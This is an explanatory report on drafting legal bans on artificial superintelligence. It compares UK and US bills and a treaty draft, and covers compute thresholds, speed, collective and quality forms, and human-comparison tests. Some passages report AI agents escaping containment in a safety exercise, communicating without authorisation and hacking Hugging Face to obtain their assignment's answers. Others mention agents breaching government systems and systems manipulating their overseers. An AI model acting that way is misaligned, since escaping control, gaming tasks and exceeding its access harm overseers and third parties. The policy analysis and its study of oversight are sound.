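# Drawing a legal line between permitted AI and prohibited superintelligence

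## What a ban on superintelligence has to separate

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical kind of artificial intelligence, far more capable than humans across most or all cognitive work. Nobody has built it, though several AI companies have made it their goal. Since 2025, campaigners and legislators in the United States and Britain have proposed laws and treaties to ban it, some temporarily and some permanently. Any such law needs a legal boundary between the AI that people may build and use and the AI that nobody may. Many products on the permitted side already exist, but courts and inspectors will have to apply the prohibition to machines that did not exist when the legislature voted on it.

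### From narrow AI to superintelligence

A narrow AI system does one job or works in one field. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins far better than any biologist could by hand, but does nothing else. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, could both summarise a contract and correct a computer program.

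An agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions toward a goal with little human direction. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* describes a 2026 case in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI firm Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment. An agent may use the same model that answers questions in a chat window, but the software around the model gives it tools and lets it keep working. A statute about "models" and a statute about "systems" can therefore cover different things. Tool AI is AI that people direct and that does not pursue goals of its own over long stretches. AlphaFold and a chatbot that waits for the next question are both tools in this sense.

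Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly matches capable humans across most cognitive work. People disagree about whether it exists yet, and there is no agreed test to settle the question. When OpenAI released its model Astra on 3 September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify, according to Axios. Three weeks later, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) still described AGI as theoretical. An example of superintelligence has to be imaginary, such as a single system that designs drugs better than the best laboratories, argues better than the best lawyers and plans better than the best generals.

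Neither superhuman skill nor breadth alone can be the test for prohibiting a system, because AlphaFold has superhuman skill and GPT-4 had breadth. A ban has to specify how much of each, in combination, is too much, and existing drafts set different limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes halting progress before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research, which is well short of superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill that US legislators Sanders and Casar unveiled in September 2026, applies the word "superintelligence" to systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, including those that only match humans, which are usually called AGI.

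### Five parts of a legal line

Every draft ban on superintelligence has to specify its target, the acts it forbids, the evidence that shows a system is prohibited, the exemptions, and who decides. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, written by the campaign group ControlAI and brought to the UK Parliament by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, is the most useful example because it is drafted as a complete statute.

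The target is what the law is about. The UK bill defines it by its ability to overcome the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The US bill defines it by comparison with human cognition, and adds a second test for systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

When the law applies depends on which acts it forbids. A ban on development applies before the system exists, so a prosecutor has to prove that a project was heading towards superintelligence. A ban on deployment applies once the system is finished, which may be too late if the system is as dangerous as the ban's supporters believe. Between these stages, someone can possess a trained model without using it, because the model is a file of numbers, called weights, that can be copied and stored. The UK bill makes it a crime to develop a superintelligence, facilitate its development,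 deploy it or operate it, but does not criminalise possession. A court must order the forfeiture of the weights, and normally their destruction, but only after convicting somebody. Someone who obtained a copy from abroad and left it on a disk would commit no obvious offence under the main prohibitions. Sanders and Casar also list development and deployment as the prohibited acts, and would have a new federal agency supervise the destruction of finished systems.

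A drafter needs evidence that a tester can observe. The UK bill relies heavily on precursors, meaning traits, techniques or resources that could lead to superintelligence without being it. A defendant can be convicted for recklessly disregarding the risk of developing a superintelligence, and the court presumes that a substantial risk existed if the defendant's work produced a "material improvement" in a listed skill such as cyberattack. The US summary covers a system that exhibits the prohibited abilities or that someone could easily modify to exhibit them, so a tester would have to estimate what the system might do after changes nobody has yet made. Scher and colleagues instead use FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. FLOP is far easier to check than an ability, but it is a proxy, a measurable substitute for what the law is meant to control.

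A drafter can state exemptions explicitly or leave them to the definition. The UK bill does not name narrow AI or tool AI as exempt. Such systems stay lawful only because they fall outside the target and the precursor provisions. Under the bill, a developer who intentionally works toward superintelligence cannot plead that the work was meant to bring benefits or was a sideline to other research. Individuals have a defence if they can show that they did not intend to take part in such work, could not reasonably have known that they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. Roll Call reports that Casar told reporters the US bill would not pause all AI and spoke of hoped-for medical breakthroughs, but the sponsors' summary lists no exemption. Scher and colleagues exempt training runs below 10^22 FLOP from approval and monitoring.

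The last part is who decides. Under the UK bill, the Home Secretary may add new precursors by regulation and, with a reasonable belief that a company is breaking the law, may order it to suspend work. Whether an improvement in a skill is "material" depends on what an expert in testing AI would conclude from the evidence available at the time. A criminal court decides guilt. The US bill would set up a cabinet-level department with an expert advisory board. The treaty draft gives the governing role to an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, with a technical body to coordinate restrictions and verification. These choices matter more as the definition gets vaguer, because whoever applies a vague definition also decides, in practice, part of what it means.

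### Banning too much and banning too little

A legal line can be over-inclusive, banning systems that the law meant to allow, or under-inclusive, allowing systems that it meant to ban. The UK bill could be over-inclusive. One of its listed skills is the ability to obtain or direct money independently, on a scale sufficient to acquire infrastructure or services, and work designed to materially improve that skill counts as facilitating superintelligence. This wording could cover a firm that sells an autonomous purchasing agent, even if the firm has built nothing that an ordinary reader would call superintelligence.

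A law that relies on an imperfect measure has to trade one error against the other. Suppose each system gets a score *s*, and the law bans every system with *s* at or above a threshold *t*. The over-inclusion rate is the share of harmless systems it bans, and the under-inclusion rate is the share of dangerous systems it permits. Raising *t* never raises the first rate and never lowers the second. Both rates can be zero at the same threshold only if every dangerous system scores higher than every harmless one. Otherwise, moving the threshold exchanges one error for the other, and reducing both requires a better measure.

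The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would prohibit any new training run above 10^24 FLOP. By their figures, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so repeating either run would be illegal, although neither model is anywhere near superintelligence. A limit ten times higher would allow both runs, but it would also let a less well-intentioned developer with better algorithms use ten times as much compute. Scher and colleagues deliberately chose the low limit because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities, and they regard the harm from setting it too high as massive.

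That reasoning depends on how one rates the danger. A drafter who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone will accept wrongly banning many products to avoid missing one superintelligence. Someone who puts the risk much lower will not, and has a further objection if the ban is criminal, because an overbroad ban could then send people to prison as well as block their products. The UK bill's maximum sentence is life imprisonment, and companies face fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

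The choice between "and" and "or" in a legal definition involves the same trade-off. Two tests joined with "and" cover fewer systems than either test alone, and two joined with "or" cover more. The US bill joins its two tests with "or".

### What permanence adds

A temporary measure can refer to current techniques, because someone will revisit it before they change too much. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. That limit was clear enough for a six-month pause, since people in the field knew roughly what GPT-4 could do. If it had been permanent, it would by now prohibit most of the industry's ordinary products.

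A permanent ban has to cover designs that nobody has thought of yet. The transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, dates from 2017, and a statute written in 2016 around the leading methods would not have mentioned it. Computing thresholds also become outdated. Scher and colleagues point out that better algorithms and data make a model trained with a fixed amount of computation more capable each year, so a fixed threshold permits increasingly capable models. They believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but concede that new development methods could weaken it. That risk is tolerable in their agreement because it is meant to last only until superintelligence can be built safely, and because the parties may change the thresholds.

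The UK bill is meant to last in a different way, by fixing its target and letting the minister add precursors as the technology changes. Its definition of an AI system mentions no technique and covers anything that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify. This makes the definition vague, since a good deal of ordinary software adapts in this way. The bill is still partly tied to present technology because it defines computing power as the capacity of circuits and devices designed or configured primarily to accelerate AI workloads. That definition suits the chips of the 2020s but may not suit those of the 2040s.

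### The proposals and their status

S.2938, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would provide for the study of superintelligence without banning it. According to Congress.wiki, it would set up a testing programme and have officials develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation.

The call for a prohibition came the next month, in a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute and signed by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of a different US bill, reproduces the statement's central sentence. The prohibition would stay until there was both "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in". The sentence does not define superintelligence, which is acceptable in a petition.

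The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues followed in November 2025. It came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned of extinction from misaligned AI. The halt in this draft is also temporary, though the drafters say it might last decades and acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

On 3 September 2026, Sen. Bernie Sanders' office announced in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new regulator had written safety rules. The sponsors unveiled the bill, still unnumbered, on 23 September. An Associated Press report in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), described it as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. On 29 September, Representative Ro Khanna announced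 a separate bill, which according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) includes a temporary ban on "recursive" AI, meaning AI that improves AI. Congress had enacted neither bill by early December.

Sobel introduced the UK bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, a procedure that gives backbenchers a few minutes to argue for legislation they propose. The government declined to back it the same day, though Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers were exploring narrower measures on national security. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support of the bill. Its second reading, when MPs first debate a bill's principles, was scheduled for 13 November, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers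 want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

That debate probably did not happen. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described a debate on 19 November, led by a Plaid Cymru MP, as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. If that is right, MPs had not debated Sobel's bill six days before. This evidence is weak, because *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026) had already announced a debate by the same MP for 26 October. But a missed debate would fit the usual fate of such bills. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that private members' bills very rarely become law, because they lack parliamentary time and government support. Sobel's bill has not become law, and it is uncertain whether it has a new date for second reading.

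### Existing systems in December 2026

AI has continued to advance while drafters work out how to write a ban. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has proved mathematical conjectures that had gone unproved for generations. Davies reports that agents have also breached government systems in Australia and the United States. But the same models still make mistakes on some tasks that people find easy.

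Under the US wording, a prosecutor could use this record to argue that some products on sale already "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks. If that argument succeeded, the ban would cover those products from its first day. The UK target is further from what current systems can do, since none has come close to overpowering the state. But existing agents can already break into computer systems independently, which is one of the bill's precursor skills. The bill's rule against material improvement would therefore have to measure improvement from the level of that skill the industry had reached on the day the Act came into force.

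## Decide which forms of superintelligence the ban covers: speed, collective and quality

When Sanders announced the US bill, he described superintelligence as "an artificial mind smarter than any human", according to Axios. That phrase suggests a single machine that thinks better than people do. It poorly describes a machine that thinks only as well as a capable person but a thousand times faster, or a million such machines working together. Either might outperform any human institution. Drafters must decide whether the ban covers these cases too, because each calls for different controls.

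### Bostrom's three forms

The usual distinction comes from chapter 3 of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defines a speed superintelligence as a system that can do everything a human mind can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter qualitatively.

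Bostrom admitted that quality is a murky idea. He explained it by comparing people with chimpanzees and elephants, whose limits do not come only from slow thinking or small numbers. He illustrated collective superintelligence with an imagined planet that has Earth's technology and a million times its population. Some 700,000 people of Newton's or Einstein's calibre would live there at once, so the planet would count as a collective superintelligence even if nobody on it was cleverer than the cleverest people on Earth. A 50% rise in Earth's population would fall far short of collective superintelligence.

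Speed helps most with long chains of steps, each depending on the last. A collective does best when people can divide a task into parts and check each part separately. Some problems may be too tangled to divide this way, and any number of human-level minds might fail to solve them. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* suggests that ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to invent general relativity. It also points out that no number of people could write an operating system in one minute.

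### Speed and the processing rate

A machine that thinks at 1,000 times human pace could spend as long on a problem in about 8.8 hours as a person who worked on it for a year (8,760 hours) without sleeping. At 10,000 times human pace, it would need about 53 minutes.

Faster thinking would shorten only the part of a project that consists of thinking. If thinking takes up a share *p* of a project's time, and a machine does it *k* times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*). With *p* = 0.9 and *k* = 1,000, the project goes only about ten times faster, because experiments, deliveries and other people take as long as before. In mathematics or programming, *p* is close to 1, and the gain can be far larger.

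A clause aimed at speed would have to compare how long a machine and a capable person take to finish whole tasks to the same standard, across a wide range of work. A limit on reading or writing speed would ban ordinary chatbots, because language models can already take in several books in seconds, as Genewein, Franklin and colleagues noted in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report from Google DeepMind. The clause would also need a numerical threshold. Genewein and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence would work at least ten times faster than the human groups it outperforms, a much lower figure than Bostrom's.

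The rate depends on the chips and software that run the model as well as on the model itself, so the same weights could be lawful on one machine and unlawful on a faster one. A speed clause would therefore mainly bind whoever operates the computers, and a customer could break it by renting faster hardware for a model that its developer had trained and sold legally.

### How many copies make a collective

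An operator can assemble a collective without training a new model, because software can be copied exactly. Suppose the operator runs *N* copies of one permitted model around the clock, each at *k* times human pace. A full-time job takes about 2,000 hours a year, so each day the copies do 24*Nk* / 2,000 = 0.012*Nk* worker-years of work.

| Copies | Worker-years per day at human pace | At 10 times human pace | At 100 times human pace |
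|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 | 120 | 1,200 |
| 100,000 | 1,200 | 12,000 | 120,000 |
| 10 million | 120,000 | 1.2 million | 12 million |

An operator who wants *W* worker-years a day needs about 83*W*/*k* copies running at *k* times human pace. Genewein and colleagues would expect a superintelligence to do better in one year than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts do in ten years on a single problem. For a group of 20,000, that means fitting 200,000 worker-years into one year, or about 550 a day. Roughly 4,600 copies at ten times human pace would work the same number of hours.

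However, hours are a poor guide to results because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of *r*, *N* copies voting on the same question are equivalent to only *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) independent voters, by a standard formula from survey statistics. With *r* = 0.1, a thousand copies are equivalent to about ten independent voters. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to estimate from a small pilot how many members of a team contribute independent evidence. As agents join, this number reaches a limit in some teams and keeps rising in others.

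Experiments with teams of AI agents also found limits to the benefit of adding more agents. Li and Gu (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, built teams from copies of one model, which passed their work along in sequence. Extra copies brought diminishing returns and sometimes made the results worse, mainly because of coordination overhead. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports that coordination helps less when a single agent is already good at the task, and that errors spread further in teams without central checking. Better organisation can recover some of the loss. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), restricting which agents could interact reduced the overhead of a growing team.

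Human science may show a similar pattern. In *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's chapter, one participant estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. Others replied that early scientists had made the easy discoveries first, and the estimate is consistent with either explanation.

Large numbers of copies can still do harm. Some work needs hardly any coordination. Genewein and colleagues mention a single batch of hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts, as well as AI that found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. A collective can also form without an operator planning it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the more than a thousand OpenAI agents involved in the July 2026 incident had communicated without authorisation.

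A collective clause therefore has to regulate coordination as well as numbers. A chatbot company may run a million copies that never communicate with one another, and a simple cap on copies would catch it while permitting a well-organised team of 5,000. The drafter could count only copies that share a goal, share memory or assign work to one another. Cost will not limit the number of copies for long. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of computing a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, so a budget that pays for 1,000 copies today would pay for about a million in five years.

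### Ability per system

A clause aimed at quality would regulate what one system can do, regardless of its speed or how many copies exist. An inspector would have to control for both by giving one instance roughly the working time that human experts had, then test whether it could solve problems that they could not.

In principle, a person with enough time and paper could work through any computer program by hand. "Beyond human ability" therefore has a practical meaning only if the law specifies how many people may work on a task and how long they may take.

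Even an impressive result can be hard to classify. Genewein and colleagues list, among other AI results, a computer-checkable proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on quantum speed-ups. An investigator could not tell from the proof alone whether the system had an insight that people lacked or tried more approaches than people had time for. The investigator would also need the records of the run, so a quality clause would have to require operators to keep them.

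### Why naming one form is not enough

Bostrom argued that in the long run the three forms can do the same things, because a superintelligence of any form could develop the technology to build the other two. He called this "indirect reach". A system's "direct reach" is what it can do by itself, and this differs between the forms. Humanity has the same indirect reach if it will eventually build a superintelligence, but Bostrom thought that any of the three forms could produce the others sooner than people could build any of them.

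If a ban named only quality superintelligence, a laboratory could lawfully run the 4,600 copies from the earlier calculation and put them to work on AI research. The laboratory would break the law if the copies built a quality superintelligence, so the ban would still have some force. But if the copies worked together as well as human experts do, they would finish in a year a project that would take 20,000 people a decade, and regulators would have only that year to notice it.

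A ban on speed alone is weaker, because output on work that divides easily depends on the number of copies times their speed, *Nk*, and an operator who may not raise *k* can raise *N* instead. Under a ban on collectives alone, the operator could raise *k*, since one copy at 1,000 times human pace puts in as many hours as a thousand copies at human pace. The single copy may also achieve more in those hours. *Superintelligence 5* argues that a fast mind can do almost anything a comparable group can, without dividing the work or spending time communicating. The main exception it considers is that groups bring together varied knowledge and approaches, though a single fast system could be varied too.

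Bostrom's argument does not justify banning everything that could eventually lead to superintelligence. Such a ban would have to close university computer science departments, since they could eventually lead to it too. The relevant differences are how quickly something could lead to superintelligence and whether the authorities would have time to intervene.

A drafter can cover all three forms by listing them as alternatives, or by defining the prohibited AI by what it can do, regardless of how it does it. The UK bill takes the second approach by targeting the ability to overcome the state. A million copies of an ordinary AI that could do this together would seem to qualify, if a court accepted them as one AI system. The summary of the US bill also refers to "systems", so it is unclear there too whether the copies would count as one.

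### Model, running system or deployment

The law could apply to the model, to the running system or to the whole deployment. The model is the easiest to regulate because a laboratory can test it before release. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues regulates the model by limiting training, but this does not restrict how many copies an operator later runs or how fast they run.

Regulating the running system, including its instructions, memory and tools, covers abilities that the bare model lacks, but can still miss what several systems can do together. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes four agents that prepare a financial analysis. One gathers news and company filings, another extracts the figures, another runs code to find trends, and a coordinator assigns the work and writes up the results. None of them could do the analysis alone, so an inspector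 who tested them one by one would miss the group's ability. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) likewise notes that verifying each agent does not ensure that the whole system is safe.

The deployment is either everything that an operator runs or everything that works together. Genewein and colleagues accept that one superintelligence may consist of millions of instances. They set the threshold above what large groups of human experts can do, which avoids the need to separate individuals from groups. That is a sensible definition, but a prosecutor would still have to prove which machines belonged to the system that crossed the threshold.

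If a single operator controls all the systems, the statute could add them together, much as tax law treats a group of companies. A network with many owners is harder to cover. Tomašev and colleagues think general intelligence may first appear in a network of specialised agents that borrow or buy one another's skills, possibly without a central coordinator or a clear moment when it arrives. They would watch for groups that routinely solve problems across many fields that no member can solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that communicate heavily. They would also tie each agent's cryptographic identity to a legal owner. This would give prosecutors someone to charge, although the owner of one agent in ten thousand may not have known what the others were doing.

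The ban would cover speed, collective and quality superintelligence only if it applied to deployments, but nobody can test a deployment before it exists. A practical draft would therefore apply the ban to the deployment and also require tests of the model before release. Large operators would have to report how many copies they run, how fast the copies run and how they are connected. For networks with many owners, the offence should require that the defendant knew about the collective or helped to coordinate it. Otherwise the law would punish people for what strangers did with their software.

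### Superintelligence made of services

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned whether a superintelligence has to be one machine. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed a model called Comprehensive AI Services, in which many bounded services together provide general superhuman ability. In his slides for a workshop that year, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, he argued that AI systems come from research and development and perform tasks. Research and development also consists of tasks, so AI can automate it too. This leads to recursive improvement spread across many tools rather than inside one machine that rewrites itself. Eventually there is a service for nearly every task, including creating new services.

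In this model, no single service needs to be a general agent. Drexler gives language translation as an example of a service that could be both superintelligent and safe. This is a problem for a ban that tests each product separately, because every service in the catalogue might be lawful as narrow AI or as tool AI while the catalogue as a whole surpassed people at almost everything.

Others doubted that AI would develop this way. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after several conversations with Drexler, treats his ideas as important but is sceptical of many of his conclusions. One economic objection is that some customers will want an agent they can tell to make money and then leave alone, which a catalogue of bounded services does not offer. If so, companies will build general agents anyway, and the ban has to deal with them whether or not Drexler was right about services.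 Drexler also did not regard services as safe in general. He warned that they could help people build dangerous agents or strengthen bad actors, and he thought the conditions for preventing agent-like behaviour from emerging needed more study.

In a later essay that revisits *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler judged that his abstract model fitted the age of language models quite well, although the technology had developed in unexpected ways. But the same general-purpose AI model now translates, programs and drafts contracts, so the boundary between two services may be only a matter of how a company packages them. A statute that exempts bounded services should therefore include a test of whether the underlying AI model is bounded too.

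That leaves services that are individually limited but superhuman in combination. Exempting them might permit a superintelligence built from separate parts, while banning them might prohibit much of the software industry. Tomašev and colleagues give some reason to think that regulators could manage such a network without banning it. Officials can observe and restrict the traffic between agents, which may be easier than working out what happens inside a single mind. They could slow transactions, isolate groups of agents or cut off a cluster that grows too quickly. But these controls require agents to operate in a monitored market separated from the open internet, and complete separation would remove much of the market's commercial value.

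### Companies, markets and research communities

A large company is already a kind of collective intelligence. AISafety.info points out that it can design every part of a smartphone, which no individual could do. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* adds the example of markets, which combine information from many people. Neither meets Bostrom's definition of a collective superintelligence, because his baseline was the best that any system could do in the early twenty-first century. He noted that humanity today might look close to superintelligent against a Pleistocene baseline.

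The boundary is less clear once these institutions use AI. A drug company with 50,000 employees and a million AI agents might greatly outperform every drug company of 2026, and many voters would be glad if it did. The comparison also depends on what technology the humans may use. Genewein and colleagues restrict their imaginary experts to the technology of 2010, since people with ever better AI would otherwise keep raising the standard. A statute needs a similar fixed date, but ordinary firms will then move closer to the prohibited level each year as their software improves. The clause therefore needs some other way to distinguish a company that uses AI from an AI collective that employs people.

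The ban could depend on how much people contribute to a system's performance. Genewein and colleagues consider, but reject for their own purposes, a definition under which a system is superintelligent if adding a large group of people to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. This definition would exempt almost every real company from the ban, but it would also exempt a dangerous system whenever its owner could point to some useful work that people still did.

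A better test is who sets the goals and assigns the work. Tomašev and colleagues would still count a collective as a superintelligence, in a weaker sense, if it hired people for narrow jobs but set its own objectives and coordinated the work itself. By the same reasoning, a firm whose managers choose the projects and can change or stop them would fall outside the clause. The law would have to examine what the managers actually do, because someone who approves ten thousand decisions an hour is not directing the work. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that a capable system might overwhelm or manipulate its human overseers.

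Markets and research communities need a separate exclusion, because nobody directs them. The simplest rule would treat AI systems as one system only if they are under common control or assign work to one another, and would disregard ordinary sales and published research. Two laboratories whose agents read each other's papers would then remain separate, as would thousands of firms whose agents bought finished products from one another. Agents that hired other agents to do parts of a job would count as one system with them, so the rule could treat a routine chain of subcontractors as one enormous system. The drafter could reduce that problem by counting only lasting arrangements above a certain size, but a collective could then escape the rule by keeping its contracts short.

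## Define the target by comparison with humans

After defining which machines count as one system, a statute must set the level of ability at which the ban applies. Most proposals set that level by comparing AI with people.

The word "superintelligence" does not by itself specify a level of capability, because some Americans now use it for AI in general. Roll Call reports that President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" made it sound fake. On 30 September the US standards agency, NIST, revised its web page *Super intelligence* (2017), which now uses that name for the agency's AI research, testing and standards. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, renamed its AI policy programme in November. Hammond's *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* applied the term to persistent, goal-directed agents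 that exceed human experts "along multiple dimensions", a description that could fit products already on sale.

### Four wordings of the comparison

The Future of Life Institute launched its petition on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The petition, *Statement on Superintelligence*, refers to AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" in a paragraph of context above the call for a prohibition. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), set a lower standard, defining superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks.

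Sanders and Casar's early summary of the US bill covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill they introduced, S.5493, appears to be narrower. It covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Fortune and Roll Call also describe AI that "exceeds" human ability, and neither mentions AI that only matches it. All three are journalists' paraphrases, but they agree on this point. The bill also has a separate test, for the power to destroy or disempower humanity, which can apply to a system that does not outperform humans in most domains or tasks.

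| Wording | Which humans | How many tasks | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petition | All | Essentially all | Significant |
| Press release | All | Most | Any lead |
| Sponsors' summary | Unspecified | A broad range | None: a match is enough |
| S.5493, as reported | Unspecified | Most | Any lead |

All four wordings have the same structure. For each task *i*, let *a*ᵢ be the system's score and *h*ᵢ the score of the humans chosen for comparison. The system is a superintelligence if *a*ᵢ ≥ *h*ᵢ + *m* on at least a share *q* of the tasks. The drafter has to choose the humans, the list of tasks, the share *q* and the margin *m*.

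### Which humans

The median adult cannot translate Portuguese, draft a patent claim or repair a database, and would score close to zero at most skilled work. Against that baseline, GPT-4 arguably exceeded human performance across a broad range of tasks in 2023. The median practitioner is a much higher standard, because the system then has to translate as well as a working translator and draft as well as a patent lawyer. Sanders and Casar specified neither baseline. A prosecutor would argue for the median adult and the defence for the best expert available, and the case could depend on which the judge accepted.

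The petition's "all humans" standard is more definite, but very demanding. To meet it, a system has to outperform the best person at each task. No human comes close to this, and a system could be far more capable than any individual for years before meeting the standard.

"All humans" could also mean each person individually or people working together. A system might design circuits better than any single engineer but not as well as a chip company. If the law compared systems with large groups of experts, as Genewein and colleagues do, the ban would apply later.

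The comparison group could also be people who use AI. If they may use the system being tested, it can never outperform them, because they can submit its answers as their own. If they may use only older systems, the statute has to set a cutoff date for the systems allowed.

### Which tasks, how many and by what margin

A count of tasks depends on how the regulator divides up the work. Suppose a regulator lists 100 tasks in ten domains, with 20 tasks in each of three technical domains and 40 spread over the other seven. A system that beats people at every technical task and nothing else wins 60 of the 100 tasks but only three of the ten domains. A clause that covers "most domains or tasks" would prohibit this system because of the task count. If the regulator had divided the technical work into few enough tasks, the same system would be legal.

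Some cognitive work, such as comforting a bereaved relative or judging a novel, has no agreed score. This makes a case much harder to prove if the law requires a system to be better than people at essentially all cognitive tasks. A law that covers systems better than people at most tasks largely avoids this problem, because the prosecutor can rely on tasks that do have agreed scores.

The word "significantly" in the petition has two meanings. In ordinary English it means "by a lot", but in statistics it means that a difference is unlikely to be due to chance, so a lead of one percentage point can qualify if there are enough trials. A lead can't be large on any task that experts already perform almost perfectly.

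These choices interact. A system might beat the median practitioner in eight fields out of ten, the top tenth of practitioners in six, the top hundredth in four and the best person alive in two. A ban on systems that beat the median practitioner in most fields would cover it, and so would a ban that used the top tenth. A ban that used the top hundredth would allow it, even though it would be better than 99% of practitioners in four fields.

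### Why the petition's definition may apply too late

A definition that requires a system to beat the best human at every task applies only once the system has surpassed people at the last task. To escape its owners' control, a system would need far fewer skills, perhaps hacking, persuasion, planning and AI research. Because these skills are part of the full list, the system would become dangerous no later than it became illegal, and possibly years earlier. Requiring superiority at "essentially all" tasks helps a little, because a prosecutor could ignore a few tasks at which people still win.

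This argument assumes that a system becomes dangerous once it beats the best humans at the dangerous skills. If a system needed a much larger lead to be dangerous, the definition might still apply before it became dangerous.

The petition calls for a prohibition on development, so the authorities could act before a system was finished, but they would have to show what the project was going to produce. Companies now supply some of that evidence. The Future of Life Institute points out that many of the leading ones have publicly made superintelligence their goal. After a ban, they would stop announcing it, and each new model would look much like the last, better than people at more tasks but still worse at some.

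There may also be little time to notice the change. The petition refers to the coming decade, but *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) cites METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. If that continues, a regulator who tests once a year could find a system well short of the line at one inspection and far beyond it at the next.

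### Why the American wording reaches AGI

On 26 August 2026, Yicai Global's *How Far Are We From Artificial Superintelligence?* described AGI as AI that can generalise between domains and perform at human level across a broad range of capabilities. Eight days later, Sanders announced a bill whose summary described superintelligence in almost the same way. A statute with that wording would ban AGI while calling it superintelligence, and a prosecutor enforcing it could have quoted Brockman's remark about Astra in court.

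Some drafters, including Scher and colleagues, want to stop AI at about that point. A legislature that agrees should name AGI in the statute, because voters and companies will expect a ban on superintelligence to allow human-level systems.

The clause about easy modification sensibly extends the summary's definition. Without it, a laboratory could train a prohibited model, add instructions that made it refuse difficult work, and sell it as a lawful one. But a modification that is easy for a laboratory with a large computing cluster may be impossible for a customer with a laptop, and the summary does not specify whose effort counts. A drafter could set a limit, for instance by counting only changes that require less than 1% of the money or computing power used in the original training run.

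The wording that journalists report from S.5493 changes the definition, but perhaps not by much. Dropping "match" makes little difference by itself, since a system that matches people will probably beat them within months. Replacing "broad range" with "most" is a real restriction, because a broad range might be a third of all tasks. The wording still lacks a human baseline. If the baseline is the median adult, some products on sale may already exceed it in most cognitive tasks, but if it is the best expert in each field, none does. Reason also argues that the bill would outlaw AI that laboratories are building today, but its objection rests on the bill's list of precursor traits, so a better comparison with humans would not answer it.

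### Grading the comparison: Levels of AGI

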